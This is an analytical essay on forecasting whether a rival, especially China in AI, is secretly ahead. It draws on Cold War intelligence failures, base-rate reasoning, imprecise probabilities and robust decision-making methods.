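These cases give very different forecasts. Suppose an American company releases a new model in December 2026. If China takes as long to match it as it did on average from 2023 to 2025, it will catch up in July 2027. With the delay from the satellite case, the date would be April 2027, and with the delay from the atomic bomb, it would be January 2031. Any event belongs to many classes, and arithmetic cannot show which one to use, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem. The recent AI cases are the most similar because they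 involve the same technology and many of the same companies. But they cover only three years, during which American companies released most of their best models. If those companies stop doing so, followers will have less to distill, and the older cases may become a better guide.

### Two atomic bombs and two opposite errors

American scientists feared a German atomic bomb before they had any intelligence about one. In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran a laboratory working on the American bomb, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have its own. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German program. Compton assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, recounts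 that others put the German lead at six months to two years.

Compton was right about what the Germans knew but wrong about what they would do. Germany decided not to prioritize a bomb at about the time the United States decided to build one. The Germans had concluded that building one would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb project was making no real progress, partly because it could easily keep track of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading atomic physicist. The Americans took longer to accept this. In January 1944, General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to treat the matter as settled while contrary reports remained unexplained. That November, Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Allied mission investigating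 the German project, inspected captured documents and laboratories and concluded that Germany had no bomb. Groves seems to have remained doubtful until Allied troops had seized the German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945. OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* confirms that the American project's staff believed for most of the war that they were in a race.

After the war, American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In October 1946, the CIA's predecessor estimated that the Soviets would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated this estimate on August 24, 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb five days later. The test came 14 months after the July 1948 estimate, which had put the most probable wait at five years. Steury observes that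 the forecasts had become more precise but less accurate.

Analysts' main evidence was an estimate of the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the country had little high-grade ore, and Western governments had restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. Analysts therefore believed that uranium was the bottleneck and that the export controls were working. They based their timetable on how long each step had taken the United States. They did not know that Soviet miners were already extracting usable ore in the Urals. Estimates of Chinese AI based on chip counts and export controls could fail in the same way.

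Analysts had better evidence by early 1947, when a source at a chemical plant in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and shipping records showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. The analysts calculated that this much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. That was more than their figures for Soviet ore allowed, so they trusted the ore figures and discounted the calcium evidence. Their June 1947 report gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb.

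Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb had made American estimates of Soviet progress worse. According to Houghton, some Americans reasoned that if Germany had failed despite its strong industry and famous scientists, the Soviet Union would take much longer. Groves thought the Soviets would need at least 20 years.

After the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950. The agency's memorandum, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, had called that date only "remotely possible", and the date it considered most likely was wrong by almost four years. A forecaster who gives both an earliest date and a probable one can claim credit for whichever turns out closer.

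The next errors included both overestimates and underestimates. In October 1949, US Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could already strike the northwestern United States with atomic weapons, although it had almost none. Four years later, the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test came as another shock to the United States, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

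### Bombers and missiles

At a 1955 air display, the Soviet Union tricked observers into counting about 20 Bison bombers, apparently by flying the same ten past the stands in different formations. Since some of any fleet is always under repair, analysts inferred a total of up to 40. In March 1956, they forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bear turboprop bombers by mid-1959. They warned that they could not be confident in these figures, but the forecast still fed fears of a "bomber gap". In the end, the Soviet Union kept only about 100 Bears in service alongside its few Bisons, so the forecast was at least three times too high.

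Photographs corrected the error slowly. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them, according to C&E Museum's *Metz, France*. The White House could then refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52 bombers. Even so, the official forecast of 1957 still gave the Soviet Union 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* notes that the 1958 forecast cut this to between 100 and 200.

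According to the same 1958 forecast, the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1962, or even 1961. Fears of a "missile gap" had begun the year before, after the Soviet missile test and the launch of Sputnik. These showed that Soviet rockets worked, but the United States had almost no information on how many missiles Soviet factories were making. The CIA (1975) called this "an information gap of major proportions".

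Analysts filled the gap by reasoning about Soviet goals. In their February 1960 estimate, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers to be very sure of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They doubted Moscow would make such an effort, and forecast 140 to 200 by mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief, who believed Moscow wanted decisive superiority, forecast 880 by mid-1964.

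By September 1961, the United States had new evidence from several sources, including photographs of launch sites. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) revised the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, a range whose midpoint was about a tenth of the earlier forecast's. The CIA had expected the Soviet Union to have 36 ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960, but it had only two, according to the Arms Control Association. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better design. The analysts had assessed Soviet technology fairly well but were wrong about how many missiles Soviet leaders would choose to build.

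British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and produced more accurate ICBM estimates, which suggests that the Americans' assumptions caused much of their error. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes how American analysts used their own country as a guide when they were unsure. They predicted that Soviet factories would deliver 500 missiles a year, based on what the American economy could do.

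American officials then made the opposite error and underestimated Soviet forces for a decade. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, collected 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that US defense secretaries had made from 1962 onward. He compared them with the forces the Soviet Union had built by 1972. Each prediction gave a low and a high figure. The low figure was never above the actual number, the midpoint was above it twice, and the high figure reached it nine times. For ICBMs, the average midpoint was two-thirds of the actual number.

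Even that comparison understates the forecasters' error, because most of the missiles they counted already existed or were under construction. Wohlstetter therefore also compared only the additions, and found that the Soviet Union added three times as many ICBMs as the forecasts' midpoints implied. Many Americans believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. The Soviet force had about that many missiles in 1964 and 1965, but it grew from 340 to 720 in the year to October 1967.

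In the 1970s, American estimates were again too high. Officials feared a "window of vulnerability", a period when Soviet missiles could destroy most American missiles in their silos. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the window never existed and that the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do.

### Biological weapons and Iraq

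The Soviet biological weapons program shows how far analysts can underestimate a program whose existence they suspect. The US bomber estimate of March 1956 reported evidence of Soviet research on anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and soon afterward set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines.

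In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States publicly suspected a weapons accident, while Moscow blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible. Western governments grasped the size of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in its Biopreparat network, defected to Britain in 1989. The network employed tens of thousands of people. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

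Analysts missed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program mainly because a biological weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory. Satellites that could count missile silos could not show what was growing inside a fermentation tank. A secret AI training run would resemble this case more than the missile gap, because the same data center can train a model or serve customers.

American analysts made the reverse mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, and that it would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. They relied on Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium, and on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological laboratories. The State Department's intelligence bureau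 disagreed about the nuclear program.

After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles. They reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. The tubes were for artillery rockets, and Curveball had made up the laboratories.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was far more advanced than Western intelligence had believed, and analysts did not want Iraq to fool them again. When they found little evidence of weapons in 2002, they took this as a sign that Iraq had become better at hiding them. This kind of reasoning makes it impossible to disprove that a rival has a hidden lead.

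### What explains the direction of the errors

Secrecy explains the size of the errors better than their direction. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper that defends the agency's estimates, stresses how hard the Soviets worked to deny the United States information. But the Soviet Union was about as secretive about its atomic bomb, which analysts expected later than it came, as about its ICBMs, whose numbers they overestimated. The direction of the error may depend more on what a rival does besides keeping secrets. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and Americans overestimated the missile force. They underestimated Biopreparat, which Moscow concealed completely.

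Budget interests explain some of the high estimates. The Air Force, which would have received more bombers and missiles to match a Soviet buildup, regularly gave the highest figures. By September 1961, the other agencies had lowered their estimates to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the Air Force still believed there had been about 50 in the middle of the year. It argued, in part, that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy implied a large force. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, had given the lowest figure in the 1960 estimate. Compton's warning about Germany also helped his own laboratory.

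However, budget interests cannot explain the low estimates. Wohlstetter studied forecasts that defense secretaries used to justify military programs. The secretaries had a reason to exaggerate, yet their figures were almost always too low. Budget interests are a better guide to which agency will give the highest figure than to whether the agencies as a group will be too high or too low.

Wohlstetter's own explanation is that a publicly exposed mistake encourages a swing to the opposite extreme. The cases fit this fairly well:

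| Estimate | Error | Previous error in the same field |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1942 | Too high | None |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1946–49 | Too low | German bomb: too high |
| Soviet bombers, 1955–57 | Too high | Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs: too low |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1957–61 | Too high | Bombers: too high; date of first ICBM test: too late |
| Soviet missiles and bombers, 1962–71 | Too low | Soviet ICBMs: too high |
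| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s–80s | Too low | None exposed |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | Too high | Iraqi nuclear program before 1991: too low |

The pattern alone proves little, because the direction changes in four of the six steps between rows, and six coin tosses would produce at least four heads about a third of the time. Stronger evidence comes from several cases in which historians can trace how one mistake led to the next. Analysts used Germany's failure as a reason to expect a slow Soviet program, and the surprise of 1991 made analysts suspicious of Iraq in 2002.

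The swing does not always happen. By 1958, analysts knew they had exaggerated the bomber threat, but they went on to exaggerate the missile threat. Both times, they misread how many of these weapons the Soviet Union wanted to build. If they had asked why the bomber forecast failed, they might have doubted the missile forecast sooner.

An AI forecaster should therefore widen the range in both directions, and be especially careful just after a surprise. In June 2026, for example, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Chinese and Japanese models had "gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". The article doesn't include what the agencies had forecast or when, so outsiders can't measure the error. The Japanese system, from Sakana AI, is also weak evidence of a new rival, because it switches between other developers' publicly available models.

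The report is plausible for China. DeepSeek had already surprised officials in January 2025, and test scores from the first half of 2026 suggest the gap is narrowing. If the agencies underestimated China, past cases suggest that their next estimates may be too high. In the same article, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he thought it quite possible that China has very good models in private. He may be right, but an analyst would need more evidence than a past underestimate to move from "China is far behind" to "China is probably ahead in secret."

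### From a handful of cases to a probability

Suppose that a forecaster wants the probability that a follower will overtake the leader within five years, and has found six past cases, in one of which the follower did. The simple frequency is one in six, or 17 percent. With so few cases, forecasters often use a rule named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an outcome occurred in s of n cases, the probability that it will occur in the next one is:

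(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Here that gives (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25 percent. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every frequency from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases, one in which the follower overtook the leader and one in which it didn't. The rule also prevents overconfidence. If no follower had overtaken the leader in four cases, the simple frequency would be zero, but Laplace's rule would give 17 percent.

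The answer moves a good deal if the forecaster adds or drops two cases:

| Change to the six cases | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Add two in which the follower overtook | (3 + 1)/(8 + 2) | 40% |
| Drop two in which it did not | (1 + 1)/(4 + 2) | 33% |
| Add one of each kind | (2 + 1)/(8 + 2) | 30% |
| No change | (1 + 1)/(6 + 2) | 25% |
| Add two in which it did not | (1 + 1)/(8 + 2) | 20% |
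| Drop one of each kind | (0 + 1)/(4 + 2) | 17% |

The choice of cases still matters after new evidence arrives. If the forecaster sees an indicator with a likelihood ratio of 3, such as the halt in publications from the earlier example, an estimate of 25 percent rises to 50 percent. An estimate of 17 percent rises to 38, and one of 40 percent rises to 67. Two forecasters who agree about the evidence could therefore disagree about whether the follower is more likely than not to overtake, just because one included two cases that the other left out.

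It is harder to count how often the trailing side overtook the leader in real races than in invented ones. The five real races considered here are the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, the ICBM, the satellite and AI since 2023. The United States clearly overtook the Soviet Union in putting ICBMs into service. Whether the Soviet Union overtook the United States in hydrogen bombs depends on whether the bomb had to fit in an aircraft. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, but the United States was taking spy photographs from space by 1960, about two years before the Soviet Union. A strict forecaster would count only the ICBM, and Laplace's rule would then give a 29 percent chance of overtaking. A generous one would also count the hydrogen bomb and the satellite, which gives 57 percent.

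Forecasters have no neutral way to settle such questions, but they can make the choice harder to manipulate. They can write down what counts as overtaking before they look at the cases, then report how the answer changes under other reasonable definitions. If the rate of overtaking is between 20 and 40 percent under every definition, a confident claim that the follower will or won't overtake needs strong additional evidence.

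### Objections to base rates

Critics point out that the cases are very few and not independent. Most come from one rivalry, and the same American agencies made most of the estimates. Many of Wohlstetter's 51 predictions concern the same missiles in the same years, so they contain much less information than 51 separate cases would.

This is a good reason to state a wide range. With one success in six cases and the same starting assumption as Laplace's rule, there is a 90 percent probability that the true frequency lies between 5 and 52 percent. But a forecaster who refuses to use past cases still has to start from some number, which will usually come from intuition or the latest news. With a base rate, others can at least see where the number came from and argue about it.

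Because there are few past cases, specific evidence should also overrule them where the two conflict. ChinaTalk's median estimate of China's computing power was 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If that were as wrong as the bomber forecast, but in the other direction, the true figure could be three and a half times as high, or almost 10 million. But the world has only about 20 million, and about 14 million of those are in the United States. That leaves about 6 million for all other countries, so China cannot have 10 million unless the world total is also badly wrong. Past errors suggest a wider range than ChinaTalk's, but the number of chips in the world limits how high it can go.

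A more serious problem is that failed estimates, such as the missile gap, get books and hearings, while accurate ones get less attention. In September 1961, analysts sharply cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs but found in the same report that new evidence strongly supported their earlier figures for medium-range missiles, though Wohlstetter shows that forecasts of the medium-range force's later growth were too low. Steury notes that the analysts who missed Stalin's bomb correctly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, which was arguably more important.

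Famous failures can therefore show how estimates go wrong, but not how often. If the seven errors in the table above came from a record that also contained 20 forgotten successes, the failure rate would be 26 percent instead of 100 percent. Choosing cases without regard to how they turned out avoids this problem. Wohlstetter did this by searching a decade of official statements for every long-range prediction of Soviet missiles and bombers. He still found a strong bias, so selective memory does not fully explain the large errors. Nobody has published a comparable list for intelligence estimates of AI.

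The objection most specific to AI is that it can help improve itself, unlike older technologies such as the atomic bomb. AI models already write much of the code used to build their successors. If this feedback becomes strong enough, a small lead might grow instead of closing, and no past race would be a good guide. Mateusz, who examined the idea for the research group Convergence Analysis, replies that nobody knows what conditions such self-improvement needs, where its limits are, or whether it can soon produce a decisive advantage. The longer that takes, the more chance and unforeseen events will affect who gains the advantage first.

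Feedback could also make a lead of the same length matter far more. If a follower is on the same path as the leader but six months behind, and capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 2^6, or 64, times as capable. A forecaster who looked only at how long past leads lasted would miss this change.

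The evidence so far is mixed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before supports the objection. But if AI were mainly helping the leaders, Chinese models should be falling further behind, and the gap between public American and Chinese models shrank slightly between January and August 2026. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because the gap could be widening if withheld American models are counted.

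A forecaster who takes the objection seriously can include it in the calculation. Suppose the follower has a 25 percent chance of overtaking if AI behaves like earlier technologies, and only a 5 percent chance if feedback makes the lead grow. Someone who gives strong feedback a 30 percent probability gets:

0.70 × 25% + 0.30 × 5% = 19%

Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will speed up its own development gets a forecast of 13 percent. Even a large disagreement about that chance changes the forecast by only six percentage points, which is less than the change from adding two past cases in which the follower overtook the leader.

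## Choosing a policy without a single forecast

Adding two past cases can move the estimated chance that a follower overtakes from 25 to 40 percent, and no rule determines which figure is right. Some theorists conclude that evidence can be too thin to support any single probability. They think officials should look for a policy with acceptable results whether or not the rival is ahead, instead of asking how likely it is to be ahead. Ministers who will never agree about the rival might still agree on such a policy.

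### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. John Maynard Keynes gave examples of the second kind in 1937, including the price of copper in twenty years and when a new invention will become obsolete. He wrote that on such matters "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" (quoted in Elga 2010, *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*).

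Keynes's point applies more to a rival's mysteries, such as whether its leaders would keep an agreement during a crisis, than to its secrets, such as how many chips it has.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage answered Knight and Keynes by showing that anyone whose choices obey a few rules of consistency behaves as if they had an exact probability for every event. An observer could discover these probabilities by offering the person bets.

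In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg described bets on which most people's choices fit no single set of probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather win $100 for drawing red than for drawing black, which implies that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather win it for drawing "black or yellow" than for "red or yellow". That implies they think black is more likely than red, because yellow wins in both of those bets.

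People seem to prefer a known chance. Red has a probability of exactly one third, while black could have any probability from zero to two thirds. Ellsberg tried his examples on leading economists and statisticians, and some of them, including Savage, stuck to their choices after noticing that they conflicted with Savage's rules. Ellsberg concluded that many people in such situations act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they don't expect it. The experiment shows that thoughtful people do this but not whether they are right to, and Elga says they are not.

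### Three policies and three possible rivals

Suppose a government leads on the public frontier but can't tell whether its rival is far behind, level or secretly ahead. It can race, it can hold its present pace and spend more on security against theft, or it can seek an agreement to limit development, verified by inspections. The payoffs below are invented and use a scale from 0 (a catastrophe) to 100 (a safe and secure outcome).

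| Policy | Rival far behind | Rival level | Rival secretly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Hold pace | 90 | 55 | 20 |
| Seek agreement | 50 | 80 | 25 |

Racing takes needless risks when the rival is weak and makes both sides reckless when the rival is equal, but it gives the best chance of catching a rival that is ahead. Holding pace works best when the lead is real. An agreement is most valuable between equals, since a weak rival gains more from it than the leader does, and a rival that is ahead has little reason to sign.

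The usual way to choose is by expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A confident forecaster gives the three states probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. For holding pace, the expected value is:

0.70 × 90 + 0.20 × 55 + 0.10 × 20 = 76

A worried forecaster gives them 20, 50 and 30 percent, and for that forecaster holding pace is worth only 51.5.

Two other rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, the government looks at the worst payoff of each policy and chooses the policy whose worst payoff is highest. Under minimax regret, which Savage proposed, it looks at how much it could come to regret each choice. Regret is the best payoff available in a state minus the payoff of the chosen policy in that state:

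| Policy | Regret if far behind | Regret if level | Regret if secretly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Hold pace | 0 | 25 | 20 |
| Seek agreement | 40 | 0 | 15 |

The government then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The rules give conflicting advice:

| Rule | Race | Hold pace | Seek agreement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, confident forecaster | 52 | 76 | 53.5 | Hold pace |
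| Expected value, worried forecaster | 39 | 51.5 | 57.5 | Seek agreement |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | 30 | 20 | 25 | Race |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 50 | 25 | 40 | Hold pace |

Each of the three policies is the right choice under at least one rule. Maximin considers only the worst payoff of each policy, which here leads to the rash choice of racing. Racing has the highest expected value only for a forecaster who thinks the probability that the rival is secretly ahead is at least 58 percent. Maximin is also too sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. If racing against an equal were worth 24 instead of 30, maximin would favor the agreement.

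Minimax regret has a different weakness: adding an option that the government rejects can change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash program worth 70 if the rival is secretly ahead and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 90, so the government rejects it. But adding the program raises the best payoff against a rival that is ahead from 40 to 70. This increases the largest regret of holding pace to 50 and that of the agreement to only 45, so the government should now seek an agreement. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, restate other faults of the rule that Savage himself had described, including that group members can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give to each possible future.

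The table is more useful for checking how much the forecasters' disagreement matters to the choice of policy. If two officials both put the chance of a secret lead at 10 percent, holding pace has the highest expected value whenever the chance that the rival is far behind exceeds about 35 percent. If one official puts that second chance at 50 percent and the other at 80 percent, they would choose the same policy and don't need to settle their disagreement.

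### A range in place of a number

Many philosophers and statisticians think that a forecaster with thin evidence should state a range of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, instead of a single number. The forecaster might give a 40 to 70 percent probability that the rival is far behind and a 5 to 20 percent probability that it is secretly ahead, with the remaining probability on it being level. Holding pace then has the highest expected value for every combination in these ranges, so the decision doesn't require a more precise forecast. In the least favorable case, though, holding pace beats the agreement by only 2 points.

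If the lower end of the range for "far behind" drops to 30 percent, some combinations of probabilities favor holding pace and others favor the agreement. The government then needs another rule, and a cautious one is to choose the policy whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. If the range runs from the confident forecaster's probabilities to the worried forecaster's, the lowest values are 39 for racing, 51.5 for holding pace and 53.5 for the agreement, so under this rule the government should seek an agreement.

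This rule gives the pessimist a lot of influence. Ellsberg proposed a compromise for people who have a best estimate but don't fully trust it:

score = ρ × (expected value under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value in the range)

Here ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1. If the confident forecaster's figures are the best estimate, the agreement scores 53.5 at any ρ, and holding pace scores higher when ρ exceeds about 0.08. The cautious rule therefore favors the agreement over holding pace only if a government has almost no confidence in its best estimate.

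A probability range also has to exclude some values to be useful. If it runs from 0 to 100 percent for every state, the lowest expected value of each policy is its worst payoff, and the cautious rule becomes maximin again. In this example, a government following that rule would race if its forecaster said only that anything is possible.

### Robust decision making

Three states and three policies fit on a page, but a real choice involves many more unknowns. Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, uses computers to handle them. It looks for a robust choice, judging each policy against its alternatives and by the values of everyone who has a say. Applied to a hidden rival, it would work roughly like this:

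1. Analysts list the policies, the unknowns, the ways in which these affect one another, and the measures of success. Officials who care most about accidents and those who care most about military strength can each have their own measure.
2. They generate many futures. With five unknowns, such as the rival's true lag and its willingness to keep an agreement, and five values for each, there are 5^5 = 3,125 futures. Testing three policies in each takes 9,375 runs of a computer model. Lempert and colleagues recommend anything from hundreds to millions.
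3. The computer searches for futures in which a policy has high regret. Analysts then look for what these have in common. They might find that holding pace usually fails when the rival is more than three months ahead and AI is also speeding up research.
4. They amend the policy to deal with those failures and test it again.
5. They choose signposts, which are observations that warn of the need to change policy, and decide in advance what each should trigger.

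The computer's role is to search for futures in which the policy fails. Lempert and colleagues argue that people are good at inventing plans but also at ignoring inconvenient facts, which a computer doesn't do. The search works only if the futures are varied. In 1893, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One expected businesses to communicate mostly by electric transmission, and another expected a three-hour working day. Nobody could have known then which predictions to believe, but a planner who prepared for all of them would have been ready for electronic communication.

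In their own test case, global sustainable development, no fixed strategy was robust, and the strategy that did best could change as events unfolded. Signposts are what make such a change possible. For a government that is holding pace, they might include:

| Signpost | Change of policy |
|---|---|
| The rival releases a model that beats the government's best withheld models on private tests | Speed up training |
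| A known data center doubles its power use, but the rival's services don't grow | Gather more intelligence and prepare to speed up |
| The rival offers inspectors access to its data centers | Open talks on an agreement |
| Thieves obtain the parameters of a leading model | Delay stronger models until security improves |

The earlier payoffs show what signposts are worth. Suppose the government holds pace, but spends 5 points to keep negotiators and spare computing power ready. If the rival is level or ahead, the signposts reveal it in time in half of cases, and the government switches to the best policy for that state. The payoffs are now:

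- far behind: 90 − 5 = 85
- level: ½ × 80 + ½ × 55 − 5 = 62.5
- secretly ahead: ½ × 40 + ½ × 20 − 5 = 25

The amended policy lowers the largest regret from 25 to 17.5, though racing is still the maximin choice. The confident forecaster loses 1.5 points compared with holding pace, and the worried forecaster loses 1.75 compared with the agreement. The amended policy is neither forecaster's first choice, but both could accept it.

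All of this depends on whether the signposts work. If they reveal the truth less than a fifth of the time, the largest regret rises above 25 and the government would have done better to save its 5 points. A false alarm could also lead the government to race against a rival that is far behind, which would cut the payoff from 85 to 55. A rival that learns which signposts the government is watching can avoid them or set them off on purpose.

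This setting is harder than most in which analysts have used the method. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) names water, energy and coastal planning among the method's uses, but coastal planners can measure sea level, and building a sea wall doesn't change it. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a military problem that also involves an opponent, choosing a mix of munitions. An analysis of the AI race would have to include the rival's reaction in each future instead of holding it fixed.

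### Drexler's case for not relying on victory

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reaches a similar position without a computer model. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that no government can have good reason to be confident of winning. A government doesn't know whether compute will remain a bottleneck, what its rival has developed or stolen, or what the rival knows about its own systems. It may not even know whether to believe its own intelligence agencies. Drexler's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

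Knowing more about the rival's models would not be enough either, because technical capability is rarely a reliable guide to military advantage. Tanks, machine guns and, recently, small drones performed in ways that armies had not expected. A war between two AI-equipped forces might involve weapons and tactics that nobody has seen.

Drexler then argues that certainty could be more dangerous than doubt. A country that became sure it was losing might see this as a threat to its existence and take extreme measures, such as detonating a nuclear weapon high above the coast. This would destroy unprotected electronics for hundreds of kilometers, including data centers, without directly killing anyone. If this argument is right, the payoff for racing against a weak rival may be lower than 60, because a rival that knows it is losing might attack.

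Drexler therefore recommends policies that help no matter who is ahead. Governments could work together on defensive uses of AI and on ways to verify limits on weapons without revealing how the weapons work. They could keep competing for now and shift to cooperation later, when AI makes large-scale production of defensive weapons possible.

Drexler calls the early steps "zero-regret options", but strictly, a zero-regret policy must be the best choice in every state, and no policy in the table is. Research on verification still takes money and skilled people from other work, so its regret is low rather than zero. The later steps are more doubtful because they require a rival that wants stability more than victory, and Drexler concedes that one side might eventually become able to dominate the other. Still, the argument shows that a government can begin some useful work before it knows who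 is ahead.

### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Strategy games are another way to find out where policies fail. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies from both countries. They can spend resources on research, spy on one another and keep some of their moves secret. The game ends with the arrival of AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

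Racing often failed in the way Drexler describes. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its most advanced system. The leader often lost its advantage anyway, because theft of research was common and several teams frequently finished on the same turn. Cutting off chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

Agreements were fragile too. Only a few games produced a deal to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually cheated. Deals that players rushed near the end tended to collapse. Deals had the best prospects when the sides built trust over years and included strict verification. It also helped to guarantee that each government would survive even if the other finished first, since the loser then had less reason to attack.

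No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 shows that a real company can behave differently, at least with models less powerful than those in the game.

Like the famous intelligence failures, the games show how a policy can fail, but not how often. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many moves on the spot, and wrote the study. They wrote up only 17 of the 43 games on the standard form at the time. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to do so. Some findings also follow from the rules. Governments often fell behind, but the designers had made companies outpace them unless they acted early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded from the games that policymakers need proposals that can work across a wide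 range of events.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise probabilities. His argument uses two bets on any claim, such as "the rival has a secret lead". The person offered the bets knows in advance that both are coming, one right after the other, and learns nothing new about the claim in between. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

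Anyone with a single probability takes at least one bet, because Bet A has a positive expected value if the probability is below 60 percent and Bet B does if it is above 40 percent. If the person's probability is instead a range from 10 to 80 percent, Bet A looks good at one end and bad at the other, so refusing it seems reasonable. The same is true of Bet B. The person may then refuse both and give up a certain $5, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

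Elga rejects two obvious repairs. The first is for the person to bet as if the probability were 45 percent, the middle of the range. A ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true would then be worth exactly $45 to them. But if the evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it should be too vague for an exact price. The second is to require the person to accept Bet B if they refuse Bet A. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat Bet B differently after refusing Bet A, because Bet B's possible gains and losses are the same as if Bet A had never been offered.

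Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make sensible sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also rejects Elga's argument and notes that models with a single probability have serious trouble representing agnosticism.

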